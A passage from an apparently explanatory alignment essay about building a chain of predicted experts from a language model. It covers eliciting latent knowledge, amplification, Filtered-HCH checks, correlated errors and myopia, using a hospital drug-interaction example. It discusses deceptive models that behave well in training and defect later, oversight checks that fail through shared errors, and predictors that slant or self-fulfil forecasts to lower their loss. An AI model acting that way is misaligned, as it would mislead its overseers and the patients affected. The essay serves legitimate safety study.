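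In Arbital's terms, the reward must be an efficient estimate of U relative to the agent, meaning that the agent knows nothing that would predictably improve the estimate. The argument covers only an agent that behaves in use as it did in training. Christiano treats worst-case guarantees separately, partly because an agent may not yet "know" that it will misbehave in some future situation.

### What exact predictions would inherit

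The idealized property concerns only the answers of a tree of people and the size of the computation they face. If P predicted every person exactly, the chain's answers and stated beliefs would match the tree's, and in that limited sense the property would transfer. But dominance depends on where beliefs come from, so the observer would also have to know that the predictions were exact, not just that the answers happened to match. The chain would also need the perfect search for advice, which an ordinary program making calls to P does not perform.

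The practical use of universality is to help an overseer assign rewards, and nobody in the chain does this. No agent is being trained to please the predicted pharmacist, so none can learn to exploit what she doesn't know. This is an advantage over the version of IDA that trains by reward, where an action that looks good only because the overseer can't see its harm will score well, and training will encourage more actions like it.

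However, the chain runs P at every node, and P may contain information that the chain's people lack. P learned from far more text than any pharmacist could read, but at each node it outputs only what one pharmacist would write. To be universal, the chain would have to dominate P.

### Thirty per cent and two per cent

Suppose the hospital asks whether its new blood thinner interacts harmfully with a common heartburn medicine. No study has tested the combination, but P's training text included patients' complaints, case notes and a lot of chemistry. When the program has P predict the result of a large future trial, 30% of the predicted results report dangerous bleeding. We can reasonably ascribe to P a 30% belief that the interaction is real. The predicted pharmacist, working with the usual references, puts the chance at 2%. P's prediction of her answer is accurate, because a real pharmacist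 would write the same.

Let X be 1 if the interaction is real and 0 otherwise. Then E₁[X], the chain's stated belief, is 0.02, and E₂[X], the belief ascribed to P, is 0.30. If the chain dominated P in the eyes of the hospital's safety officer, her estimate would stay at 2% after learning both numbers. But if she knows that P has a good record of predicting trials, she will justifiably move most of the way to 30%.

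The difference could easily change the decision. Suppose 500 patients take both medicines, a real interaction would cause serious bleeding in one in fifty of them, and the new drug would prevent two strokes among them. At 2% the hospital should expect 0.2 extra cases of bleeding (500 × 1/50 × 0.02), and switching looks sensible. At 30% it should expect three, and if a serious bleed is about as bad as a stroke, these patients should stay on the old drug.

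Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, treats the property as a formal version of honesty. On his reading, a system has it if its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. P fails this test even if it is honest in the sense that matters to the chain, which is that it outputs its best estimate of what the condition implies. The 2% is an accurate report about pharmacists. It misleads only a reader who takes it for a very capable model's own best estimate, which is an easy mistake to make when she knows she is using such a model.

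She can't fix this by asking P for its real opinion. According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page by the AI research group EleutherAI, the most common approach in practice is some variation on asking the model what it thinks. But with P, the question only adds to the text P is conditioned on, and the reply is whatever someone would plausibly write after it.

Asking for a predicted trial recovered the 30%, and developers should use this trick wherever a fact would show up in some record. It works less well where the record would be wrong. If doctors would blame the bleeding on the patients' age, P will predict case notes that list age as the cause, however much P has learned about the chemistry.

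### Eliciting latent knowledge

The general problem of extracting information that a predictor has but its predictions don't show is called eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) adds a planner to the example of the diamond in the vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the planner picks a series whose footage looks good. Some of these plans replace the diamond with a fake. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap, but the footage doesn't reveal it. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

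The obvious remedy is to add a "reporter" to the network, a part that answers questions using the predictor's internal states, and train it on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. But two very different reporters would do equally well on those scenes. A direct translator puts the information in the predictor's internal states into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers differ only where the footage would fool people, and people can't label those scenes correctly. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces them.

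The predicted pharmacist is a human simulator. In research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), this is a failure in a reporter, but the chain's designers asked for it. Predicting people more accurately can't close the gap, because a more accurate pharmacist would only give the 2% more reliably. The ELK report by Christiano and colleagues raised a related worry that as large language models surpass human abilities, it may become unclear whether their words explain their own beliefs or only predict what a human would say. In the chain, the words are predictions of what a human would say by design.

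### Giving the chain the evidence, or more people

If P learned about the interaction from documents, perhaps the pharmacists can read them too. Christiano's reasons for optimism about universality support this idea. Suppose a computation reaches its conclusions by short deductions from a few general rules. People who can see the data it learned from can check that the rules fit the data, follow the same deductions, and come to trust the conclusions on the same grounds.

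To move from 2% to 30%, the pharmacist must raise her odds from 2:98 to 30:70. By Bayes' rule, she is missing evidence that is 21 times as likely if the interaction is real as if it isn't. Three independent clues would be enough if each were 2.76 times as likely. They might be a laboratory result about an enzyme, a cluster of case reports and an odd pattern in the prescription records. A tree handles this well because the program can give each clue its own call and have one more person combine the replies.

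But P's estimate could equally rest on about 306 independent clues, each only 1% more likely if the interaction is real. A competent pharmacist wouldn't report any one of them. She would write in her summary that she found nothing of note, and the person above her would combine three hundred such summaries and confidently conclude that there is no interaction. A statistical program could add up the clues, but someone in the tree would first have to know which ones to count.

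A larger tree might still learn what the predictor knows by doing science, proposing explanations and testing them against the records. The ELK report considered a generous version of this, in which debate or IDA supplies honest AI assistants that speed up human science as far as the budget allows. It argues that gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of a network's weights during training, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than reasoning that people can follow. For example, training a model to predict how a protein folds may take far less computation than training one that can also explain why. Using invented sizes for illustration, the tree of 88,573 people would process about 443 million tokens if each call used 5,000. A training set of ten trillion tokens is more than 20,000 times as large.

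Christiano and colleagues also considered searching directly for the picture of the world that would let people predict best. But that picture may not include familiar things such as diamonds, and then people can't use it to answer questions about diamonds. Similarly, the most accurate account of how patients respond to medicines might not contain anything a pharmacist would recognise as a drug interaction.

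These objections are worst-case arguments. The report rejects a method if it finds one plausible way for the method to fail, however unlikely. The objections are therefore a good reason not to rely on a larger tree, but they don't show that it would usually fail. Pharmacologists have found many drug interactions by reading case reports, and a tree of predicted pharmacists, which could keep reading without tiring, might find many more.

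### Looking inside the predictor

Interpretability tools would reveal P's knowledge more directly, but their users would still have to translate what they found. Christiano imagined a program that simulates a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. One could ascribe extensive beliefs about Alice and Bob to the program, although it represents only atoms. A universal overseer would have to find a "bridging hypothesis" that links the atoms to facts about people. Christiano hoped that the right hypothesis would stand out, because it would also explain much that the overseer already knew, and that finding it wouldn't be much harder than finding the simulation.

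Research on reporters has looked for features that would distinguish translators from simulators. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human beliefs, so penalising complexity in training might favour translators. In the ELK report's counterexample, the predictor's internal model grows, and translation gets more complicated while the model of a person stays the same size, so the simulator eventually becomes the simpler of the two. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) discusses testing how well another model can predict human behaviour from a reporter's internal activity, since success suggests a simulator. Much of P would fail this test simply because P is meant to predict people, so the test would have to isolate the reporter from the rest of P.

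If such a tool worked, the program could show the 30% to the predicted pharmacist and let her reconsider, or print it beside her answer. Hubinger and colleagues would also welcome tools this powerful because developers could then condition a predictor on facts instead of observations, but they don't think their approach strictly needs them.

A tool that reads only P might miss the reasons behind a harmful answer. Hubinger imagines replacing a deceptive system with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. The table is just as dangerous, but it does no reasoning, so an inspector looking for hidden beliefs will find none. Distillation could have a similar effect in practice if a powerful system trained a simpler one and left it with harmful answers but not the reasons for them. Hubinger concludes that an overseer needs to understand the process that produced a system as well as the system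 itself. He thinks this is easy to include in a definition but expects it to be hard to guarantee for a real system.

For the chain, the process to examine includes everyone who wrote P's training text. Suppose the drug's manufacturer knew about the bleeding and spent years filling the web with reassuring articles. P would then predict reassured pharmacists, and its own estimate might also be 2%. Perfect interpretability tools would find no concealed 30% estimate, because the manufacturer's knowledge never reached P. Under IDA, each round of distillation adds another process to examine. The chain has only P's original training, but millions of people wrote the text used in it, and some of them had commercial motives.

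### Trust and truth

Dominance depends on what an observer would trust, and Rohin Shah pointed out that convincing but invalid arguments would also satisfy the definition. The idealized candidates are especially vulnerable, because a perfect search for the most convincing argument may find one that convinces for the wrong reasons. Christiano replies that Φ can be almost any information about the two sets of beliefs. If a computation has a plan to trick the overseer, learning about the plan would not lead the observer to expect it to work. He concedes that a trick will sometimes succeed by luck. He would also show the people in the tree only inputs they can handle sensibly, and has proposed a variant, Filtered-HCH, that checks its own transcripts for malicious reasoning.

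Restricting inputs also deprives people of knowledge they could use only with more in front of them. A tree of people restricted in this way might be universal only from the viewpoint of an observer who lacks the same knowledge. Christiano told a commenter that people should be fairly happy to learn that they would expect good outcomes from an AI if they didn't know much chemistry. That attitude is sensible for AI safety as a whole, but it offers little reassurance to a hospital whose question is about chemistry.

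The chain has a more everyday version of Shah's problem. Predicted professionals write like professionals even when the evidence is weak, and a more impressive letterhead in the condition may raise the reader's trust without making the answer more accurate. The safety officer can partly check for this by collecting interactions that researchers discovered after P's training ended, along with suspected ones they ruled out, and scoring both the predicted pharmacists and P's predicted trials on them. If the trials do much better, she knows roughly how much the pharmacists miss on questions of that kind. She can't run this test on questions that nobody ever resolves.

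### When human knowledge is enough

Perhaps the chain doesn't need dominance. Hubinger and colleagues wrote their proposal to find out what predictors can safely do without a solution to ELK. They agree that using a predictor directly for planning will probably require some access to its latent knowledge, but point out that planning is only one use. A hospital that consults the chain instead of a human pharmacist gets the same 2% she would have given. It is no worse informed than before, and as long as P only predicts, the 30% doesn't influence the advice.

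This is a good reply for a hospital that wants a second opinion on a decision that people already make. But it gives up part of the reason for building a large tree, which was to answer questions beyond any one person's ability. It also fails once someone uses the chain's verdicts to search for a plan. Suppose the program generates 1,000 dosing schedules and keeps the one that predicted pharmacists rate highest. Ten of the schedules cause a harm that pharmacists can't foresee, and the chemistry behind the harm also makes those ten look unusually effective. A schedule picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of the ten, but the top-rated schedule very probably is one.

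The search has found the pharmacists' blind spot just as a rewarded agent would, even though P hasn't tried to deceive anyone, so the hospital needs an overseer who dominates P after all. Hubinger and colleagues warn that developers could do the same thing on a much larger scale. They think that training a model to take actions that lead to futures a predicted human approves of might be enough to build artificial general intelligence.

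## Errors and malicious reasoning across many predicted steps

A tree of answers can fail even when almost everyone in it is honest and competent. If ten people each have a 1% chance of ruining a joint decision, the decision goes wrong 9.6% of the time. In the tree of 88,573 people, a one-in-a-million chance per person produces an 8.5% chance of failure, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance makes failure nearly certain. These figures assume that a single bad node spoils the final answer. That assumption is too pessimistic for ordinary slips, since a pharmacist who misreads one price will seldom change the recommendation, but it is more accurate for malicious reasoning that reaches the top of the tree.

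### Ideas that spread because they persuade

Christiano worried that HCH might contain malicious reasoning even though every node is the same well-meaning person. People in the tree pass ideas to one another in their questions and replies, and ideas that readers are more inclined to repeat become more common whether or not they are true. In a tree of, say, 10¹⁰⁰ people, this selection could be much stronger than the selection that produced human beings. Evolution produced creatures with their own purposes although nobody intended it, and selection among ideas might likewise produce arguments that lead people towards an end nobody in the tree chose.

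Small differences in persuasiveness can affect whether an idea spreads or dies out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person who believes an idea mentions it in all three of her subquestions, and that each reader has a 40% chance of believing it. Each believer then creates 1.2 more on average, so one believer at the top leads to about six at the tenth level down. If the chance is 30%, each believer creates only 0.9 more on average, and the expected number at the tenth level is 0.35. In a much deeper tree, an idea with a 40% chance could take over whole branches while one with a 30% chance died out.

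The ideas that last are probably ones that people repair, so that someone who hears a garbled version passes on something closer to the original. Such ideas can arise without an attacker. The suspicion that a manufacturer is hiding something can work like this, because missing evidence looks like part of the concealment. A cruder trick, such as a pattern of flashing lights that brainwashed viewers into copying it, would stop working once somebody copied it slightly wrong.

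An accurate predictor reproduces people's susceptibility to persuasion. P has also learned from slogans, chain letters and conspiracy theories, which are common in its training text because people kept repeating them. The hospital is protected mainly by the small size of its trees, since ideas have little chance to compete within a few thousand calls. This protection weakens as developers build larger trees for harder questions.

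### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed separate remedies for two kinds of failure. One of them, reliability amplification, is for an agent that fails at random. In his model, the agent behaves well with probability 1 − ε and adversarially with probability ε, whatever the question. The procedure samples three such agents and lets them talk to each other. Each agent proposes an action, then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

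The chance that at least two of the three agents are adversarial is about 3ε², which is negligible when ε is small. The chance that exactly one is adversarial is about 3ε. If the group chose a proposal at random, it would pick the adversary's a third of the time, so the failure rate would still be about ε. The procedure therefore helps only if good agents can recognise good proposals better than chance. If they can, repeating it may greatly reduce the failure rate.

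Combining several agents' answers to reduce errors is harder than taking the majority result from three computers running the same calculation, because working computers all give the same answer. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents with different good answers can't agree on any of them, no procedure will get the failure rate below 1%. The agents also need roughly equal abilities, since a superintelligent adversary could talk two humans into almost anything. Arguing also takes time away from working on the problem.

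In a sequence of decisions, three planners may each have a sound plan, but once the group takes the first step of one plan, the other two planners may not know how to continue it. The chain largely avoids this problem because a predicted person has no private memory between calls. The text that wins the vote goes into the next condition, and P continues from there. The assumption of equal abilities is a bigger problem for the chain, because one of the three calls might predict an AI author instead of a person, and that author could be far more persuasive than the other two.

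### Security amplification

Majority voting makes errors more likely when the question itself misleads most of the voters. If some wording in a case file leads 90% of predicted pharmacists to give a dangerous answer, a majority of three will give it 97% of the time. Christiano proposes security amplification to deal with such inputs. He measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly, and wants each round of amplification to multiply that difficulty.

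One of his examples is an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". His proposed method, meta-execution, never shows any one agent the whole input. One agent sees a single word and answers questions about it, while another handles "the sentence with list of words [x]" without reading the words. The agents can also vary their own wording at random. An attacker then has to engineer a situation in which the agents are likely to produce the phrase themselves, instead of just typing it.

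Misleading arguments are harder to handle. An agent could ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], again without reading them, and then consider whether the steps that convinced it should have. A false argument might pass any number of these reviews, though Christiano found it hard to construct a plausible example. He later added a note saying that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible. A commenter also objected that small harmless operations can often be combined to carry out any computation. Attackers already exploit this in ordinary software by stringing together harmless fragments of a program, and a similar attack on the tree wouldn't need to corrupt any single agent.

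A chain can use the same method by splitting the case file before P predicts anyone's response to it. Later rounds of distillation will then not introduce new weaknesses, as they might under IDA. But real pharmacists seldom write about "premise [a]", so P has little evidence of how they would answer.

### Filtered-HCH

Christiano proposed Filtered-HCH as a way for the tree to check its own reasoning. A person answers a question as before, but sends her subquestions to further copies of Filtered-HCH. Before her answer goes back up the tree, a procedure called Filter reviews the transcript of the questions, subquestions and answers behind it. Filter queries Filtered-HCH twice, first for the best argument that the transcript is problematic, and then for a judgment on whether, given that argument, the transcript should count as problematic. Filter runs this pair of queries three times and takes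 the majority verdict. If the majority finds a problem, the person who asked the original question receives the symbol ⟂ instead of an answer.

Suppose a predicted statistician tells the hospital's predicted physician that the safety board has already settled the question of bleeding and nobody needs to look at it again. The physician trusts this reply because it comes from a colleague. A reviewer looking for problems might point out that no document records this ruling, and a second reviewer who reads that objection would probably reject the transcript.

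This works only if the reviewers can detect whatever fooled the physician. Christiano's hope that they can rests on ascription universality. If malicious reasoning in a tree includes a plan for getting past its readers, a somewhat larger tree should be able to understand that plan too. The chain handles this problem better than it handled P's unstated 30% estimate, because reasoning spread across several predicted people has to appear in the text they exchange, but Filter still can't read a plan that exists only inside P.

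To see how much filtering could help, suppose a computation turns malicious with probability ε = 0.000001, whatever the input, and a check uses k = 100 times as much compute as the computation it reviews. The check has 100 times as many opportunities to go wrong, so it fails with probability kε = 0.0001. If three checks fail independently, a majority of them fails with a probability of order k²ε² = 0.00000001. (The exact figure is about three times higher, because there are three pairs that could fail.) The majority verdict is therefore more reliable than the original computation, even though each check is less reliable. This gain depends on the checks using little enough compute, as well as on their independence. With this ε, k²ε² is smaller than ε only if k is below 1,000.

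If all three checks share a fault, they fail together and the probability of failure stays at 0.0001. By this measure the filter is worse than no filter, since an unfiltered computation turns malicious with a probability of only 0.000001. The measure is strict because it counts wrongly blocking a good answer as a failure. The filter can't write a malicious answer, but malicious reasoning that controls which answers it blocks can still mislead everyone above it.

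### Three checks from one predictor

The amount of sharing that would cancel the benefit is surprisingly small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for how often two checkers fail together:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between failures. For equally reliable checkers, ρ is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. With both rates at 0.0001, the formula gives these results.

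| Correlation ρ | Chance that two given checks both fail | Compared with ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001 | 100 times lower |
| 0.01 | 0.00000101 | about the same |
| 0.26 | 0.000026 | 26 times higher |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 times higher |

A majority of three fails at least this often. A correlation of just 0.01 removes the whole benefit, and Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.26 between language models from different families. Those models failed far more often than once in ten thousand claims, so the figure may not apply to very rare failures. But a design that needs a correlation below 0.01 needs strong evidence that the correlation is that low.

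Three calls to P are unlikely to be that independent. If P always returns its most probable output, sending it the same text three times produces the same verdict each time. If P samples randomly, repeated calls protect against an unlucky draw, but not against a fact that P lacks or a situation that it misreads on every draw. Developers could vary the conditions so that P predicts how a toxicologist, a statistician and a malpractice lawyer would each review the transcript. Their errors would differ somewhat, though the same weights would produce all three reviews. An argument in the transcript that persuades intelligent people in general might also persuade all three reviewers, even if they were predicted by separate models or were real people.

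IDA's nodes aren't independent either. Its assistants are copies of one model, and even in HCH every node is a copy of one person, so the chain differs from IDA only in degree. The chain may benefit from using one P to predict many different people, while IDA's model imitates one amplified overseer. IDA's advantage is that it has a real overseer, whose errors don't come from the model's weights.

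Hubinger and colleagues similarly note that when a predictor is run many times in parallel, its failures may be independent or shared. The chance of a failure grows with the number of runs if failures are independent, but not if they are shared. If all 88,573 nodes shared a single one-in-a-million fault, the tree would fail once in a million times instead of 8.5% of the time. Shared faults therefore lower the tree's chance of failure but make its checks useless. Ensembling, which Hubinger and colleagues also mention, combines several outputs and can help only to the extent that their failures differ.

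### How often different models make the same mistake

A developer might try to make errors more independent by using predictors from several companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that this gives less diversity than one might expect. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. Each question had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

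Some wrong options are tempting, and people would choose them too. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. They found correlated errors again when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. That task is closer to professional judgement, although its "errors" are departures from the researchers' own ratings.

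Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between the judges' errors (ρ) was 0.391. By a standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member (71.8%), while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

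The same measure for human annotators was 5.79, so a panel of real people seems to contain more independent opinion than a panel of models. Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 annotators chose it, but people disagree on many of the items, so some of the models' errors were defensible readings. The judges also date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes will overlap more if the trend Kim and colleagues found continues.

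How often models fail together varies by subject. When every model in a pool is wrong, no vote among their answers can be right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that this happened on 5.2% of questions in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, which limits any method of combining the answers to 94.8% accuracy. On 130 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, the 52 models in a pool were never all wrong on the same question. Correlations between pairs of models can't determine this rate for three or more models, so the hospital would have to measure directly how often its three reviewers fail together.

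Improving each reviewer may help more than diversifying them. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models from five families judge true and false claims from five datasets. They read the models' judgements from their text and with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, pairing across families raised that share slightly. Using probes instead of text reduced the share from 13.3% to 9.1%, entirely because the probes were more accurate.

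Gorbett and colleagues also devised a test for shared errors that needs no answer key. It pairs each claim with its negation. The hospital could ask two predicted reviewers whether the new drug causes more bleeding than the old one, and ask separately whether it causes the same amount or less. If both reviewers accept both claims, they share at least one error. The test misses reviewers who are consistently wrong, and a careful predicted expert is more likely to be consistently wrong than to contradict herself.

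### Long tasks in small steps

Voting has worked on at least one very long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call gave a small language model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned one move and the resulting position. MAKER discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these tended to go with confused reasoning. It accepted a move once that move was three votes ahead of any other.

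If each reply is correct with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the correct answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If the model makes each move correctly with probability p = 0.999 and there is no voting, it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the model completes the whole task about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But when p is below one half, voting makes errors more likely. At p = 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct move from 40% to 23%.

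Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping, another puzzle, in which two blocks of pieces swap places. Most moves were easy, but on a few hard ones the model o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. With 11 pieces on each side, voting raised its success rate from 14% to 76%. With 12 on each side, which takes 168 moves, voting raised it only from 0% to 16%. Their method, also called LEAD, raised it to 56%. When the model's first answers disagree, LEAD has it plan eight moves ahead from recent positions, then counts votes across the overlapping plans. This improvement is another reason to show a predicted pharmacist more than a fragment of the case, but security amplification relies on fragments.

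The hard steps differed from model to model, so Pushkin and Abbé think combining models might help. On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the models' errors overlapped. A likely explanation is that lapses in following a known procedure depend on quirks of the individual model, while mistaken beliefs about the world come from training text the models share. A hospital's questions are more prone to the second kind of error.

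Both puzzle experiments supplied the strategy, and each step had a correct move. The studies of shared errors also mostly used questions with fixed answers. None of these experiments tested whether a persuasive falsehood spreads from call to call. Meyerson and colleagues also deliberately gave their agents tiny tasks instead of human roles, and MAKER counts answers as votes for the same option only if they match exactly. Ten predicted physicians could recommend the same drug in different words, so the chain would need a way to judge which answers agree, and that judgement would usually come from P too.

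## Myopic training and predictions that affect their own outcome

Voting and filtering protect a tree best when its faults are independent. They would be much weaker if P selected its answers for their effect on later calls, because every answer, including the reviewers' verdicts, could then serve the same aim. IDA guards against this in its assistants with myopic training, which doesn't reward a model for the later effects of its answers. The chain seems to have the same protection, since P learned by predicting one small piece of text at a time.

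### Objective, model and person

"Myopic" can describe a training objective, a model or a person. A myopic objective scores each answer separately, so an answer about drug interactions earns no extra credit for leading the physician to ask easier questions later. A myopic model chooses each answer only for that answer's score. A myopic person would think only about the sentence she was writing, but people also think about how their readers will respond. A pharmacist may phrase a warning strongly because busy physicians skim, or leave out a doubt that would restart an old argument.

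An accurate prediction of what she writes includes her strong phrasing and omits her doubt. P can therefore be perfectly myopic and still output the kind of text that people write for its effect. Reproducing such text is also much of what makes the predictions useful. A reader commenting on *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Hubinger's coauthors Rubi and Johannes, pointed out that imitating someone who plans ahead is usually valuable because of that person's planning.

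### What myopia was meant to prevent

Hubinger's argument for IDA concerns the model. He made it for imitative amplification, the version that trains the model to imitate the overseer, so a manipulative answer scores well only if the overseer would have written it.

The main purpose of keeping models myopic was to rule out deception. A deceptive model behaves well in training so that it can pursue something else later, which makes sense only if its objective depends on later outcomes. An overseer might struggle to spot deceptive reasoning, because a deceptive model could disguise it. Hubinger hoped that myopia would be easier to verify. The overseer, helped by an earlier model and interpretability tools, would inspect each new model for myopia or penalise departures from it throughout training. He warned that the penalty might produce models that pass the inspection without being myopic.

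He also mentioned a more mundane benefit of myopic training. A non-myopic assistant might simplify its answers to make the person who consults it easier to predict, which would make the answers less useful even if the assistant had no hostile aim.

The version of IDA that trains by approval is myopic too, since the overseer judges one answer at a time. But myopia removes only the incentives to affect what happens after the current answer is scored, so it doesn't remove the incentive to flatter the overseer within that answer.

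In theory, the chain satisfies the same premise as imitative amplification. Pre-training scores a language model separately on each token, based on the probability the model assigned to it. Hubinger and colleagues describe this objective as highly myopic, "at least on its face". They also define a predictor as myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as good as it can and never worsens an early one to make later ones easier. Such a predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so.

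A developer still has to check whether P satisfies this definition. The chain needs one such check, whereas IDA needs one for every generation. However, the chain has no amplified overseer from an earlier round to do the check.

### From a myopic objective to a myopic model

A myopic objective doesn't guarantee a myopic model, because different policies can earn the same score in training. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle, a system that only answers questions, trained on historical records. One possible policy maximises total accuracy over every question the oracle will ever receive. Once deployed, it would steer people towards asking a rapid stream of easy questions. Another policy minimises total inaccuracy and would discourage people from asking anything. On historical records, both policies give the same answers as a myopic oracle, because the oracle's answers can't affect which record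 comes next.

One commenter found this worry strange because they thought oracles would obviously be myopic by default. Rubi and Johannes agreed that myopia was more likely than not, but replied that nothing in training pushes towards it and that nobody could yet test for it. Another commenter warned that myopia is easy to lose in practice. Developers usually follow pre-training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people like, and this can make the model less myopic. A developer who wants the model to stay myopic therefore has a reason to build the chain from a model that has only been pre-trained, even if it is harder to use.

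### Forecasts that come true because someone announced them

Even a perfectly myopic model can gain by influencing the world, because a prediction may change its own chance of being right. Suppose the hospital asks P how likely its doctors are to be using the new blood thinner in a year, and circulates the answer. If P announces 50%, the doctors hesitate, and the chance that they switch is 50%. If P announces 95%, the pharmacy stocks the drug, everyone treats the switch as settled, and the chance becomes 95%. Each figure is a fixed point, meaning it is accurate once people have heard it.

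Log loss, the usual measure of error for such forecasts, distinguishes between them. If P announces probability p and the real chance is q, the expected loss is

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)].

With p = q = 0.5 this is 0.69, and with p = q = 0.95 it is 0.20. A predictor that accounts for its own influence will therefore choose 95% over 50%, although nothing about the drug supports that figure. This happens even if the predictor considers only the current question.

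Training could produce an oracle that simply reports its estimates instead of one that maximises its score. Rubi and Johannes give the example of an oracle with fixed points at 80% and 30%. A score-maximiser announces 80%, because its expected loss is 0.50 there and 0.61 at 30%. An oracle that simply reports its estimates has no preference between the two, so it chooses in some other way, and Rubi and Johannes don't know how. They see some reason to expect this kind of oracle, since both kinds have to estimate the probabilities and only the score-maximiser needs a further calculation.

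A score-maximiser may also announce a probability that it expects to be wrong. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, writes φ(p) for the real chance of an event after someone announces p. If, for illustration, φ(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the only accurate announcement is 60%, with an expected loss of 0.673. The best-scoring announcement is 82%, which is 11 percentage points too high because it raises the real chance to only 71%. It still lowers the expected loss to 0.638 because the event has become less uncertain.

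Errors of this size seem to be common. In the simulations for *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), predictions were often wrong by more than 5–10%. Standard scoring rules reward honesty only if forecasts don't affect events, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They proved that no rule can do this for more than two outcomes, and a language model's next token has many thousands of possible values.

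The danger grows with the predictor's influence. Hubinger and colleagues fear that a predictor that takes its own influence into account would favour highly predictable worlds, possibly including ones where people are dead, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. People would presumably refuse to carry out a plan that P expected to end in disaster, so a self-fulfilling prediction has to look acceptable to those who hear it. This offers limited protection if they can't judge a complicated future, or if each of them does better by going along with a bad one, as when investors sell because a trusted forecast says prices will fall. Rubi and Johannes are somewhat less worried. They argue that a prediction has to look good enough for people to act on it, and that there may be no pressure for it to look better than that.

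Most predictions in the chain don't affect their own outcomes. When P predicts what a pharmacist would write, no real pharmacist reads the prediction before writing, so it can't influence what she writes. The problem returns when the program calls P for a forecast that people will act on, such as the result of a future trial. If doctors are told that P predicts a 30% chance of dangerous bleeding, they may monitor the trial's patients more closely and change the result.

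### Replies that become conditions

The problem also returns when another call is conditioned partly on P's output. Hubinger and colleagues raise this in a footnote on serial factorization, in which a program repeatedly feeds a model's output back into the same model. A more agentic model might choose early predictions that make later ones easier.

Suppose a pharmacist asked about an unusual combination of drugs would write a detailed discussion 70% of the time and otherwise refer the physician to a standard handbook. If P assigns those probabilities, its expected loss on this reply is 0.61. If it assigns 90% to the handbook reply, its expected loss rises to 1.64, but the program then samples that reply far more often. The handbook reply leaves less to discuss, so suppose it makes each of the next ten replies easier to predict, lowering the loss on each by 0.5. The table shows the loss on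 the first reply and the total after adding the extra later loss from the detailed discussion.

| Probability given to the handbook reply | First reply | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (accurate) | 0.61 | 4.11 |
| 90% (slanted) | 1.64 | 2.14 |

A myopic P gives the accurate figure. A P that minimises the total skews its prediction, and the hospital gets a chain of bland replies that seldom mention the interaction. No single reply would look suspicious, because real pharmacists sometimes refer people to handbooks.

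A predictor that counts only its current score could behave in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might be uncertain which call in the series it is answering. It might also reason acausally, treating its own choice as evidence of what similar systems choose. If P slants its answer in every call to help with the others, each call's task is easier than if it slanted none. Rubi and Johannes conclude that acausal reasoning can cancel the benefit of myopia. The chain is unusually vulnerable to this because all its calls use the same weights.

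Parallel calls are safer in one respect. The statistician, the pharmacist and the accountant in the blood thinner example don't see one another's replies, so none of them can make another's reply easier to predict. But all three replies go into the physician's final call.

### Training on records that have already closed

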